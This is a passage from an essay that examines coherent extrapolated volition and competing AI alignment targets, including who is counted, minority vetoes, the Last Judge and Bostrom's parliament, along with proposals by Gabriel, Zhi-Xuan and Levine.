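Yudkowsky also suggested that distant volitions should be able to forbid things more easily than they can require them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. He doesn't think the machine should fill our lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it probably should stop us destroying the cheesecakes we have. This caution seems sensible, although forbidding can be just as drastic as requiring. For example, if a machine forbids a surgeon to operate on a dying child, it largely decides what happens to the child.

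He changed his mind about these rules within two days and said so in the same essay. Requiring very wide agreement before the machine changes anything important also makes it hard for the machine to correct its programmers' mistakes. So he came to see the rules as suggestions for a society people might eventually choose, rather than as part of the starting procedure.

### When people's volitions don't agree

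Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says that the machine should not intervene where people's volitions don't agree. For example, it should stop another AI from turning people into paperclips, since almost everyone would want it to, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, since people would still want different ones.

This works well for pizza, because people can eat different ones, but Ruth, Simon and Tess have only one house. If a machine leaves the matter alone, the house stands empty and the roof leaks, which all three may like least. Their volitions agree that something should happen, but not on what. Arbital has a more useful suggestion for a smaller case, in which two people want different kinds of juice and you can bring only one. If there is no juice that both would like, you can flip a coin. The siblings might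 all prefer drawing lots to an empty house, and might even think it fair, so they could agree on a procedure while still disagreeing about what to do with the house.

According to Arbital, one purpose of the proposal is to find a method that people can agree on even when they disagree about the answer. Two honest physicists may disagree about the mass of the electron and still accept the same experiment as a way to settle it. Similarly, people with different moral views could agree now, before any of them knows the result, that a future machine should consult everyone's extrapolated volition. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A physicist whose view is contradicted by the experiment has a reason to think she was wrong about the electron, but someone whose moral view conflicts with the volitions of humanity may learn only that she is in a minority.

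### Who is counted

Yudkowsky would start with the idealised preferences of all living humans. He opposes giving each person a separate machine that serves only them. A procedure that consults everyone together could decide to hand power back to individuals. But if the programmers began by dividing the world among individuals, they would have to get the rules for how those individuals deal with one another right the first time, because there would be no common procedure for changing them.

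He also raises the case of infants. A six-month-old doesn't wish to become an adult, and a machine that predicted what the baby would want from the baby's mind alone might not arrive at anything like an adult. What counts as helping Ruth's baby would therefore have to depend partly on other people's volitions. This seems reasonable, but it weakens the claim that each person's good depends only on their own corrected attitudes.

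Arbital defends leaving animals out on the grounds that humans can include them later. If people would come to care about animals after more thought, the machine will act on that. Including animals from the start might be hard to undo if it turned out to be a mistake, and the extrapolated wishes of some animals could be dreadful. The living can likewise include the dead later.

But the same argument would let the programmers start with only themselves and leave it to their own extrapolated volitions to include everybody else. Arbital recognises this problem and adds a political reason to start with all living people. They might resist a project that ignores them, and "everyone now alive" is an obvious boundary for strangers to settle on. Arbital includes young children and remote tribes who have never heard of AI partly because they will live in the future the machine shapes, so leaving them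 out would be unfair.

A reader's comment on Arbital denies that the boundary is so obvious. Other people might propose counting everyone who has ever lived, future generations, or every creature whose volition a machine could extrapolate. A rich woman might propose weighting people by their present influence. The reader doesn't endorse her view, but argues that equal weights may not be the best way to avoid a fight, because they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The proposal for equal weights appeals to both fairness and keeping the peace, but the fairest weights may differ from those that best keep the peace.

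### Minorities and vetoes

A procedure that counts everyone's idealised preferences may still treat some people badly. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80 per cent of people would be selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the voters. They might also vote to stop counting the preferences of the other 20 per cent.

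He still refuses to include a bill of rights in the starting procedure. If he wrote down ten rights, he says, he would get at least three wrong, and he would be making a decision that belongs to humanity. He hopes that extrapolated people would adopt such a bill themselves. But leaving the rights out could also be a mistake, because even if three of the ten were wrong, the other seven might still protect somebody.

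Yudkowsky allows a final safeguard, the Last Judge, but he is uneasy about letting people from the past veto the future. The judge would be one tolerant, broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone but disgusted by marriages between black and white people. Even some abolitionists might have wondered whether abolition was worth it.

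That is a good objection to trusting one judge's sense of disgust, but it doesn't show that people should have no say. The judge would decide for billions of people who never saw the plan, whereas Hobhouse's citizen wanted to take part in decisions, not to have somebody else approve them. Bosanquet, who wrote in a footnote that "in principle, actual individual assent is not needed", is closer to Yudkowsky here, though Yudkowsky does hope that people will eventually be wise enough to govern by direct vote.

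Arbital describes another safeguard, meant for the case in which most people turn out to be selfish.

1. The machine works out the volition of everyone alive.
2. It works out the volition of those who contributed to the project, and asks only whether they would accept the first result.
3. If they wouldn't, it returns to everyone's volition but removes those parts that would ignore other people's wishes if they had unchecked power.
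4. It asks the contributors' volition about the new result, and shuts down if the answer is still no.

The third step is roughly fair, because the people it leaves out have little reason to complain that others acted without consulting them. But the contributors have a veto that nobody else has. The machine also goes by what their extrapolated selves would approve, so it may record approval from a contributor who objects now.

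Arbital suggests that the machine might combine volitions by a method of Nick Bostrom's, in which representatives of different views negotiate as in a parliament. A small group that cares intensely about one subject, such as the treatment of animals, could then use most of its influence on that subject. A more technical objection is that negotiators need to know what happens if they fail to agree, and in Bostrom's original version each of them then has a random chance of becoming dictator.

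A note added in 2023 accepts an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer. For the other 99 per cent, let a good future be worth +1, an empty one 0, and the future the cruel people want −100. If the 99 per cent would all choose the same good future, the random dictator is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. That is worse than nothing, so they would gain by handing all the world's resources to the cruel 1 per cent in exchange for a promise not to hurt them. A rule meant to protect minorities with strong feelings would give the whole future to the worst of them. One could choose a different fallback, but then someone has to decide which fallback is fair before the bargaining starts.

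### Yudkowsky's later view

In the note, Yudkowsky says that anyone who can't reliably see this problem isn't clever enough to carry out the proposal, and that he may be one of them. He adds that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it anyway.

The rest of Arbital's account is almost as cautious. It presents coherent extrapolated volition as the ideal goal for a superintelligence that people know how to direct perfectly, but says that nobody should try to build it into their first advanced AI. The machine would have to pursue an open-ended task on its own, the goal refers to itself, and even phrases such as "know more" involve value judgements that a programmer would have to make precise. Arbital recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks, and perhaps agreeing on extrapolated volition as the aim of a second one. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value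 Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, had also called the proposal a candidate for the best solution, but one that might be very difficult to implement, so he looked for less ideal solutions that might be easier.

### Other targets for AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) whether an AI system should follow instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Suppose a man asks a digital assistant to order him cigarettes every week. If it follows his instructions, it orders them. If it follows his informed preferences, it has to consider whether he would still want them if he understood the risks. If it serves his interests, it considers his health regardless of what he prefers. If it follows moral values, it also considers his daughter, who has asthma and breathes the smoke.

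Gabriel thinks values are the best of these targets, partly because what one person wants, or what is good for that person, can harm somebody else. But people disagree about values. He therefore argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality and give it to machines. One might look for principles that many moral outlooks already support, such as human rights, or ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. One might also combine people's views by voting or some other method.

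Reflection has a smaller role here than in coherent extrapolated volition. Ruth only has to consider whether a principle is fair for her to share with people who disagree with her, so nobody has to predict everything she would want if she had a vastly better mind. But fairness doesn't settle every question about who is included, and she and Tess may sincerely disagree about which principle is fair.

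In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right starting point. A preference ranking leaves out much of what people mean when they call something kind or dishonourable, and some values may not fit on one scale. The usual theory of rational choice also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They therefore propose that each AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated by everyone the role affects. An AI that marks exams, for example, should use criteria that pupils, teachers and employers can accept, rather than try to satisfy the pupils' idealised preferences, since most pupils might still want high marks.

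Bosanquet would have liked the emphasis on roles, since he thought people express their individuality through their distinctive contribution to a larger whole. But he trusted existing institutions to interpret what people want, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to work out the standards themselves, which is closer to Hobhouse's view. The proposal also does not need one ranking for all of humanity, because different systems can serve different purposes. However, someone still has to decide whom a role affects, and negotiations, like votes, can fail.

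They can also take too long for a machine that has to decide in seconds. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Sydney Levine and colleagues, including Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan, propose that an AI should estimate what the affected people would agree to under the right conditions, using quick rules where these are good enough and more careful reasoning where they aren't. This is practical, and people do something similar when they decide whether a neighbour would mind their borrowing a ladder. But the neighbour can come home and say that he does mind. If an AI tells him that he would have agreed under better conditions, he is in the position of Hobhouse's citizen, overruled by his own supposed real will. He needs some way to make his actual objection count.
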